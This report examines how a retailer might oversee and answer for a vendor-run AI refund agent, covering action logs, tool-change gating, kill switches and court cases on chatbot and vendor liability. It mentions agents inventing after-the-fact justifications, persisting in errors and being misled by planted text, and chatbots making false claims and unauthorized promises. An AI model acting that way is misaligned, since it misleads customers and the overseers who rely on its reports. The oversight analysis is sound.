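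Railway's fix is an example of the second kind of change. Its deletion command kept the same name but began waiting 48 hours instead of deleting data immediately. That made the command safer, but a customer who relied on it to erase personal data immediately would need to know about the delay.

One response is to save the tool's description and list of inputs when the tool is approved. The gateway compares them with the current version and, if they differ, blocks the tool until somebody approves it again. If the retailer runs the tool on its own servers, it can also keep the program at a fixed version and update it only after testing.

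When a tool runs on another company's servers, the retailer can't prevent changes to the program behind the description. It can rerun a few test queries every day and limit what it sends. If the gateway allows only an order number through to the tracking tool, a new request for phone numbers will fail regardless of the tool's description. When the vendor's agent connects to the tool directly, the retailer has to rely on the vendor for these checks.

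Keeping versions fixed also delays security repairs. A corrected spelling mistake in a description could go through after a quick look, but a new input or power should trigger the full review.

### What an action log should contain

An action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent did, with which tool and on whose authority. For the sofa refund, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
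|---|---|
| **Action number** | 48213, which also appears in the payment system |
| **Agent and version** | Customer-service agent, version 4.2 according to the vendor |
| **Authority** | Acting for the retailer, with permission to create refunds; no manager's approval yet |
| **Request** | The customer's message, with a link to the chat |
| **Tool and parameters** | Refund tool; order number; $2,000; original card |
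| **Rule applied** | Refund policy, version 7: hold anything above $200 |
| **Result** | Held; manager refused; no payment |
| **Time** | Requested 2:03 p.m., held 2:03 p.m., refused 2:20 p.m. |

The rule and its version are easy to leave out of the log. If the retailer raises its refund limit to $250 in May, it will need to know in August which limit applied to a refund in April. Solozobov notes that ordinary logs record effects, such as a payment, but often omit why the system allowed the action. The gateway can supply the retailer's part of that explanation by recording which rule it applied.

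The agent's own explanation is less dependable. Some practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed called records of an agent's reasoning a "gold-mine" for finding faults. But one developer in the Microsoft study estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and just as confident when it was wrong. Solozobov warns that models can invent a justification afterward and recommends tying the justification to checks run by ordinary software. The retailer could keep the explanation as a clue, in a field separate from the facts.

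The retailer should keep its own copy of the log, even if the vendor provides a good one. Otherwise, in a dispute over the refund, the vendor would control the evidence about its own product. The vendor might also delete old records, go out of business or cut off the retailer's access when the contract ends. With two copies, the retailer can look for differences, such as a payment that appears in its own log but not in the vendor's.

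The vendor might also suspect the retailer of editing its copy of the log. To prevent this, the retailer can keep the log in storage that lets staff add entries but not change them. It can also send the vendor a hash of each day's log, so the vendor can detect any later edit.

In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails critical or highly critical for trusting an agent. But Shi and DiFranzo caution against recording everything, because detailed logs can expose customers' data and employees' work to people who don't need to see them. The refund log can use a payment reference instead of a card number. A customer who wants to challenge a decision needs only the action number, the reason and somebody to contact.

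### Disputes the log can settle

Now suppose that the $2,000 refund did go out. The retailer's own records would answer some questions about it but not others:

| Question | Are the retailer's records enough? |
|---|---|
| Did the agent request $2,000, or did the payment system get the amount wrong? | Yes |
| Did a manager approve it? | Yes |
| Had the retailer's staff set the limit to $2,000 by mistake? | Yes, if the log includes the rule's version |
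| Did the agent promise the refund to the customer? | Yes, if the retailer has the chat |
| Did the vendor change the agent that week? | Only if the version label is reliable |
| Did the vendor's hidden instructions favor a quick settlement? | No, this needs the vendor's instructions |
| Did text planted in a document mislead the agent? | No, unless the retailer has everything the model read |
| Did a new model cause the mistake? | No, this needs the vendor's records and perhaps the model provider's |

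The retailer can therefore prove what happened more easily than why it happened. If the outcome of a dispute depends on who caused the mistake, the retailer will need the vendor's records.

Solozobov argued in April 2026 that these records often stop where a vendor's system begins. A company can make its own agents record each task they receive, the limits on it and the work they hand off, but it can't make another company's hosted model or agent, such as the outside billing agent, do the same.

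Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision and rates how readily four types of system produce them. Systems with fixed rules produce five of the six by design, and systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three. Teams of AI agents produce none without extra record-keeping. Linked records would partly supply four of the six, but only if every company in the chain cooperated.

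One person devised the categories and assigned the ratings, without testing them on systems in use. The score of zero applies to groups of agents that delegate work freely, so a single refund agent with three tools should do better. The comparison is still a good argument for the gateway, whose fixed rules produce reliable evidence about the retailer's part of a decision, however opaque the agent is.

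Shi and DiFranzo's study, from August 2026, looked at what public documents reveal. They collected 63 documents about systems that can take actions, all from 2020 or later. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, one researcher judged how clearly it described various controls:

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
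|---|---|---|
| The tools or systems the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
| A record of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| A pause before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The many "partly" ratings came from documents that mentioned human review or rollback but omitted details such as when the review happened or which effects were reversible. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from a general design framework, not from a document about a working agent.

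These numbers don't measure how often deployed agents have such controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and most were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints process. The 17 other documents showed a similar pattern, but that is a small group. No second researcher rated the documents independently, and many of the ratings required judgment. The study is most useful to buyers as a list of questions. For example, a vendor that advertises "full visibility" may keep detailed records of the refunds an agent issues without giving anyone a way to stop them.

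### Stopping an agent

One practitioner asked Elsayed and Jones, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" The retailer needs more than one kill switch. It should first block the agent at its own gateway, which takes seconds and doesn't require the vendor's help. It should then revoke the agent's credentials, since some tokens may keep working for a few minutes, and ask the vendor to shut the agent down. Until the vendor does so, the agent can still promise refunds in the chat, so the retailer should also remove the chat window from its website.

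Stopping an agent quickly matters because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it. The gateway can stop refunds automatically if they pass, say, $5,000 in a day. A partial stop is often enough. For example, the agent could go on answering questions about deliveries while employees handle the refunds.

Stopping the agent can leave work half finished. There might be 40 open chats, six refunds waiting for approval, and two more that the gateway has sent to the payment system without getting a response. Employees can take over the chats. The retailer should cancel the six waiting requests so that a manager doesn't approve one later without knowing about the shutdown. For the other two, it has to look up the action numbers in the payment system first, because sending the refunds again could pay the customers twice.

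A shutdown may also leave records that disagree. For example, the agent may have marked an order as refunded but not sent the payment, so the customer is still owed the money. An employee can find such cases by comparing the action log with the orders and payments.

Other effects are permanent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an email to the wrong person, which nobody can unsend once the recipient has read it. Many other actions can be reversed only if the company has prepared, for instance by making a backup. The retailer should therefore decide how to undo each type of action before giving the agent the tool for it.

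Work that the agent has passed to another company may continue after the shutdown. The retailer should ask the billing company to cancel any open tasks and confirm which ones it has already finished. Before restarting the agent, the retailer should issue new credentials, rerun the refund tests, and clear the old queue so that the agent doesn't resume the task that caused the trouble.

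## When the deploying organization is liable

A customer who loses money because of a company's AI agent can usually bring a claim against that company, even if it didn't build the agent and can't explain what the agent did. Courts and regulators have mostly applied the same rules to AI software as to a company's employees and website. But the case law is still thin. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers responsibility for an agent's actions unsettled in the United States, and the most relevant rulings elsewhere concern chatbots that gave wrong information, not agents that moved money.

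### How the agent's act becomes the deployer's

If the retailer's agent harms a customer, the customer may have several legal routes:

| Route | What the customer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The agent made a promise that the customer could reasonably believe the retailer had authorized | It promised a full refund in the chat |
| **Misleading statement** | The information was wrong, and the customer lost money by relying on it | It gave the wrong deadline for returns |
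| **Negligence** | The retailer chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly, and this caused the loss | The retailer never tested how it handled refunds |
| **Statutory duty** | The retailer didn't do what the law requires | It refused a refund that the customer was legally owed |

Contract claims draw on the law of agency, in which an "agent" is a person who acts for another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that it may act. The retailer's $200 limit restricts only actual authority. A customer who has never heard of the limit can argue that the AI agent had apparent authority because the retailer put it on its website to handle refunds. The retailer can also ratify an unauthorized deal, for example by keeping the returned sofa after learning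 of the deal.

Agency law doesn't fit AI agents exactly, because a legal agent has to consent to act for the principal and software can't consent. But companies have long been able to make contracts through machines. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a contract for a company even if no employee reviewed what it did.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that agency law is right to place the risk of unauthorized promises on the business, because the business chooses the chatbot and sets its procedures, while customers can't tell which promises are authorized. The business has less control when a vendor runs the agent, but customers still can't tell which promises are authorized.

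In a negligence claim, a court would look at how carefully the retailer chose its vendor, tested and monitored the agent, and responded to problems. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to change quickly, so that oversight that seems reasonable today may later count as careless. Records showing that the retailer tested 300 refund cases and fixed the problems it found would be evidence of care, but records showing that it launched the agent despite 12 wrongful refusals in testing would support the customer's claim.

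The retailer might argue that its vendor is an independent contractor, since a business usually isn't liable for a contractor's negligence. That argument wouldn't excuse the retailer's own carelessness in choosing the vendor, or release it from duties that the law places on the retailer itself, which lawyers call non-delegable. For example, a retailer that hires a vendor to process refunds still owes its customers those refunds.

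Courts have treated AI agents as tools that somebody chose to use, and none of these routes requires a court to treat an agent as a legal person. An agent can't own money or appear in court, so a customer with a claim against the agent alone would recover nothing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travelers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days after buying the first. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

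In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this implied the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission." Later accounts often attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

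Moffatt won against Air Canada on negligent misrepresentation. Tribunal member Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot. Rivers also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada's defense based on its fare rules failed because it didn't supply a copy of them. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

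Moffatt v. Air Canada is famous but has little authority as precedent, because a British Columbia small-claims tribunal decided it, and the tribunal's rulings don't bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal held no oral hearing. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case couldn't establish whether a company might escape liability by proving that it had tested the software carefully or that an outside vendor had caused the error.

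### Later rulings on chatbots

A German case from May 2026 came closer to those questions. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. When a user asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. Neither had that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm and has published the judgment.

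Aesthetify defended itself much as a deployer of a third-party agent would. It argued that a contractor had built, configured and trained the chatbot, that the training material contained no false claims about the doctors, and that nobody could establish what had caused the answer because the software worked autonomously. The court held that the answers were still the company's own conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit what it told people. It didn't matter that no person had decided on the answer or could trace how the software produced it. Under German unfair competition law, the company was also responsible for its contractor.

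The court's main evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot was that the company had been able to stop its false claims. After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off and then modified with a new instruction and a keyword filter. This reasoning relies partly on hindsight, since blocking a known error is much easier than anticipating it. But the court also found that people considering cosmetic procedures would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company should have prepared for the question before launch. The court didn't decide whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

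The court ordered Aesthetify not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awarded patients no compensation. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two doctors as liable, though the judgment is against their company. The ruling wasn't final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Later in May, a Munich court similarly treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026).

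A Chinese court reached a different result on an unauthorized promise. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a chatbot gave a man named Liang the wrong location for a university's main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, reasoning that AI can't express legal intent, so its output wasn't a binding offer from the company. The court also noted that the developer had warned users about inaccurate answers.

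Neither the Chinese nor the German court treated the chatbot as a person. The Hangzhou court looked for an intention behind the particular promise and found none. The Hamm court considered the decision to use the chatbot enough for liability, although its case involved a misleading statement, not a promise. Liang was using a general AI service, and few people would believe that its developer had authorized a bet about a university campus. But a customer who is offered a refund by a retailer's own refund agent has much better reason to believe that the retailer authorized the offer.

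As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot's statements to consumers.

### When an agent enters another company's website

A deployer can also face claims from businesses whose websites its agent visits. The leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, involves Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

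On March 9, 2026, a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that it needed Amazon's authorization as well as the user's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains.

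The appeals court based its reasoning on how the product works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. The judges considered the assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser.

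The ruling assesses only Amazon's chances at an early stage of the case, and only under the two anti-hacking laws. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Cooley adds that the result might differ if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that Amazon can still enforce restrictions through its terms of service.

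Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The reasoning protects the vendor of such an agent more clearly than it protects the deployer. Suppose the retailer's staff use an outside agent to order from a furniture maker's website, whose terms prohibit AI agents. If the agent works through an employee's browser, the retailer would probably count as the one accessing the site. A hacking claim might fail because the retailer has a valid account, but the furniture maker could close the account or sue for breach of its terms. If the agent contacts the site from the vendor's servers, the vendor loses its best argument under the ruling, and the retailer is still bound by the terms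 it accepted. Eric Goldman, in comments below McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. Before giving an agent a login, a deployer should find out which computer will contact the site and whether the site's terms allow agents.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants in civil suits from using the defense that an AI they "developed, modified, or used" caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers anyone who "used" the AI, it applies to deployers that had no part in building it.

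AB 316 doesn't make the deployer automatically liable. The customer still has to prove a claim such as negligence, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (each party's share of the blame). If the retailer's agent refused a refund the customer wasn't entitled to, the refusal caused no loss. If the vendor had secretly changed the agent the night before, the retailer could argue that the vendor was partly at fault.

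The deployer of an opaque agent may find foreseeability the easiest part of a liability claim to contest. The retailer could argue that it couldn't have anticipated a particular fault in software it couldn't inspect. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact cause, and customer-service agents are known to give wrong answers about refunds. A judge might also see little difference between "nobody could have predicted what the AI would do" and the defense that AB 316 prohibits. The retailer would have a better case if it could show that the agent had passed its tests for that situation.

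Regulators have taken a similar position. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL in *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" wouldn't excuse deceptive practices in the state.

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on March 9, 2026, states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, "even if someone else designed or provides the AI agent." A business that buys an agent should check that the supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the agent to comply with consumer law, and may break the law itself if it doesn't check. The CMA also expects businesses to test agents before deployment, have people regularly review their decisions, and correct problems quickly.

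The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) guidance on AI agents isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. Businesses that break that law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA doesn't explain how a business should check a supplier that keeps its agent's instructions secret. It suggests using the guidance in discussions with the supplier, and a retailer could also bring the results of its own tests of how the agent handles refunds.

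### Deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education and decisions about credit. An online retailer's refund agent would normally fall outside these categories, but the duties would apply if the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants.

The EU has postponed these duties, though many guides still give the original start date of August 2, 2026. Under the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Parliament adopted the change on June 16, 2026, and the Council followed on June 29. Deployers therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act as of December 2026, but laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights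 already apply to them.

Article 26 will require the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. The deployer must suspend the system if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. A deployer whose vendor holds all the logs could therefore comply and still have none to consult after an incident.

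Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider. If the retailer starts using a general office agent to rank job applicants, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and becomes responsible for the system's design, documentation and accuracy, even though it can't inspect the system. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give targeted access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt the system for high-risk uses. In that case, the retailer would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfill them.

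*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act also divides responsibility for human oversight badly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with a stop button or something similar. Providers can build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers to carry out. But the paper contends that the Act barely requires deployers to do so, even though deployers are closest to what the system does. According to the paper, deployers must appoint a competent person and monitor the system, but their general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight.

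Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organize the work, but it describes that work as "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." If a vendor's instructions required a recruiter to review every rejection and a retailer reviewed one in 50, it would be hard to argue that the retailer had complied.

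That reply works only when the instructions are specific. A vendor could write "ensure appropriate human oversight," which would give the retailer almost nothing specific to do. It could also demand human review of every action, which would protect the vendor on paper but defeat the purpose of using an agent. The deployer's duty therefore depends heavily on a document the vendor writes, which a buyer should read before signing the contract.

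### A mistaken refund and a wrongful refusal

Suppose the agent promises a customer $2,000 for the damaged sofa, but the retailer's payment system blocks the payment. If the customer paid $2,000 for the sofa, a full refund is believable, and the retailer's secret $200 limit would be a poor defense. If the sofa cost $300, the customer would struggle to show that it was reasonable to believe the promise. In the United States, a promise is usually binding only if the customer also gives something in return, such as agreeing to send back the sofa or drop the complaint.

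A claim for misrepresentation could be worth much less. It would put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement, as in Moffatt's case. If the customer had spent $150 shipping the sofa back because of the promise, the claim might cover only that.

If the $2,000 refund has already gone out, the retailer bears the immediate loss. It could try to reclaim the money from a customer who lied about the damage or pretended to be a manager. An honest customer who accepted the refund to settle a complaint would have a good argument for keeping it. AB 316 wouldn't affect the retailer's loss, because it limits what a defendant can argue when someone else claims to have been harmed. Any repayment by the vendor would depend on its contract with the retailer.

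A wrongful refusal is a more serious legal problem. Suppose a British customer reports a faulty sofa 20 days after delivery, and the agent refuses a refund because the 14-day period for changing one's mind has passed. UK law generally gives buyers 30 days to reject faulty goods for a refund. The retailer owes the refund whether the mistake came from its own settings, the vendor's instructions or a new model, and the customer doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless. The CMA advises businesses to check that refund agents apply the right time limits.

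If the agent made the same mistake with 400 customers who had each paid £500, the retailer would owe them £200,000. If its worldwide turnover were £40 million, it could also be fined up to £4 million. A cap in the payment system wouldn't catch these refusals, because the agent never requested a payment. To find them, the retailer would have to review a sample of the chats in which the agent refused a refund, and check complaints for customers who had given up.

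### Liability for what the deployer could not see

Deployers have some reason to call this unfair, since people are usually at fault only for harm they could have avoided. The retailer might test the agent, set sensible limits and read every notice from its vendor, yet still owe money because the vendor changed a hidden instruction overnight. The vendor could perhaps have prevented the mistake with a single test.

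But a customer can see even less of the agent than the retailer can. If the retailer weren't liable, the customer would often bear the loss and have no contract with the vendor under which to recover it. Employers are already liable for employees' mistakes, even though they can't inspect employees' thoughts. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* adds that if companies weren't liable for AI's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace workers with AI even when it made more of them. The essay accepts that full liability might make some uses of AI unprofitable.

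The retailer could also have limited the harm without reading the vendor's instructions, by checking a sample of refusals every day or sending all complaints about faulty goods to employees. If it decided these precautions cost too much, it accepted a risk on its customers' behalf.

The complaint is stronger against fines than against refunds. By returning £500 it already owed, the retailer loses nothing it had a right to keep. A fine punishes misconduct, so it would be hard to justify for a retailer that had tested the agent, discovered the vendor's secret change within a day and repaid everyone affected. Such a retailer could cite the CMA's emphasis on testing and quick correction, though the guidance doesn't guarantee leniency.

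The retailer's best complaint is against its vendor. If the vendor caused the 400 refusals but its contract limits damages to a year's fees, the retailer may bear most of the loss from a mistake it didn't make. Excusing the retailer would only pass that loss to its customers. A fairer rule would make the vendor bear a larger share, either by requiring it to reimburse the retailer or by making it directly liable to the people harmed, as job applicants are trying to establish in *Mobley v. Workday*.

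## When the vendor is liable

A person harmed by a vendor's software usually has no contract with the vendor and can't sue on its warranties. But they also never agreed to the liability cap in the retailer's contract. If another law gives them a claim against the vendor, they can seek their full loss.

Negligence is the most general claim of this kind, but it works better for injuries than for lost money. US and UK courts often refuse to make a business compensate strangers for purely financial losses, because the business could then be liable to an unlimited number of people for one error. If a vendor's agent wrongly refuses a customer's £500 refund, the customer would do better to sue the retailer, which owes the money anyway. A rejected job applicant may have a stronger claim against the vendor under discrimination law, and an injured customer may have one under product liability law.

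### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case concerns hiring software. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its products (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another came from a company where he was already doing a similar job as a contractor. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

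Mobley argues that Workday, the company, is the legal agent of the employers that use its software, and the case depends on this legal sense of "agent". He doesn't have to show that the software is an AI agent. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, only compares an application with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

Federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Rita Lin, the federal trial judge in northern California who is hearing the case, relied on that wording in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin ruled that a vendor can be directly liable if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The ruling applies whether the vendor uses people or software to do the work.

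Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling doesn't make every software company a legal agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes those over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. But Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, and at this stage Lin had to assume that was true.

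Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, for lack of facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The main remaining claims were for disparate impact, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever its purpose.

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a low standard, similar to the one for a motion to dismiss. The order's only effect was that other applicants would be notified of the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The figure of 1.1 billion that often appears in accounts of the case is the number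 of applications Workday's software processed, not the number of people who joined or whom the software rejected.

Three more orders came in 2026. On March 6, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin also dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how screening software could detect cancer or asthma. Lin allowed the plaintiffs to amend the complaint, and they added that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

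In May, a magistrate judge decided what evidence Workday had to hand over. On June 22, Lin accepted the revised disability claim and let the plaintiffs proceed under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin instead followed a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

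On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer chooses which features to switch on and each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says there's no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of the people who joined the collective. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

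| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Can a vendor be an employer's legal agent under these laws?** | Yes, according to the trial judge; no appeals court has reviewed the ruling |
| **Was Workday the legal agent of these employers?** | Undecided; the allegation survived a motion to dismiss |
| **Did its tools disadvantage protected groups?** | Undecided |
| **Can applicants over 40 sue together?** | Yes for now, but Workday has asked the judge to reverse this |
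| **Can applicants bring disparate impact claims under the age law?** | Yes, according to the trial judge; two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't |
| **Does California law protect applicants who live elsewhere?** | The plaintiffs have alleged enough to proceed; the facts are undecided |

No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, though summaries of the case sometimes suggest that vendor liability is now established.

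### The evidence the applicants could not get

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the tools treated different groups. They asked Workday for its internal bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026.

Attorney-client privilege normally protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test code and results are engineering work, which a company can't make secret by involving a lawyer. Beeler found that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and not just supervised, that the testing was done to obtain legal advice, and that Workday had never submitted the results to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and compare can reveal legal thinking, even when the raw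 data isn't privileged.

Workday had also published a fact sheet saying it tests for bias. Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests didn't waive the privilege. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if Workday told the court that the tests had found no bias, because a company generally can't use favorable results as a defense while keeping the data behind them secret. Lin left Beeler's decision in place on June 24.

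The plaintiffs couldn't get the applicant data from Workday for a different reason. A party to a US lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contract says its customers own their data. The contract lets Workday disclose data under a court order, but Beeler held that this didn't give Workday the right to obtain the data on demand. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work it out.

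The plaintiffs did get the reports that Workday files with the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools for its hiring, so the reports could show whether it knew of differences between groups. But they can't show how the tools performed at hundreds of other employers. In November, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analyzed age because the data they had obtained didn't include it.

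Workday's contract and legal strategy may not be the only causes of that gap. In January, Lin said that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If they had worked faster, they might have obtained more data from individual employers. Even so, it is much harder for a claimant to subpoena hundreds of companies than to get everything from the vendor.

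The privilege is reasonable because companies might test less, and leave more problems unfixed, if every bias test could become evidence for the other side. But vendors now have a reason to put their most revealing tests under their lawyers' control, where neither customers nor applicants can read them. The protection isn't automatic, and Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts Beeler's decision with two others in which privilege failed because lawyers had played little or no part.

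A retailer that uses screening software is better placed than the applicants to detect possible discrimination, because it has the data. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software recommends 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The women's rate of 12% is 60% of the men's rate of 20%. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, as a rule of thumb, so the retailer should investigate even if it knows nothing about how the software works. To make such comparisons, it would first need a lawful way to collect the applicants' sex, age or race, since the software may not record them.

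Owning the data also makes the retailer the obvious target for a subpoena. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate access to their applicant and scoring data and to the vendor's bias tests. A vendor may refuse to share tests it wants to keep privileged. The retailer could instead ask for a separate test, meant from the start to be shared with customers. It should also save the scores and the recruiters' decisions, because it may need both to show whether the software affected who got hired.

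### Vendor liability after Loper Bright

Until 2024, US courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, took down its guidance on AI in hiring. If the case against Workday depended on the commission's views, it might now fail.

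In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, Chang (2026) argues that *Loper Bright* strengthens the case for vendor liability because it requires courts to find a statute's best reading for themselves. The discrimination laws say "any agent" without defining the term. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, an undefined term with a settled meaning in the common law, or judge-made law, normally keeps that meaning.

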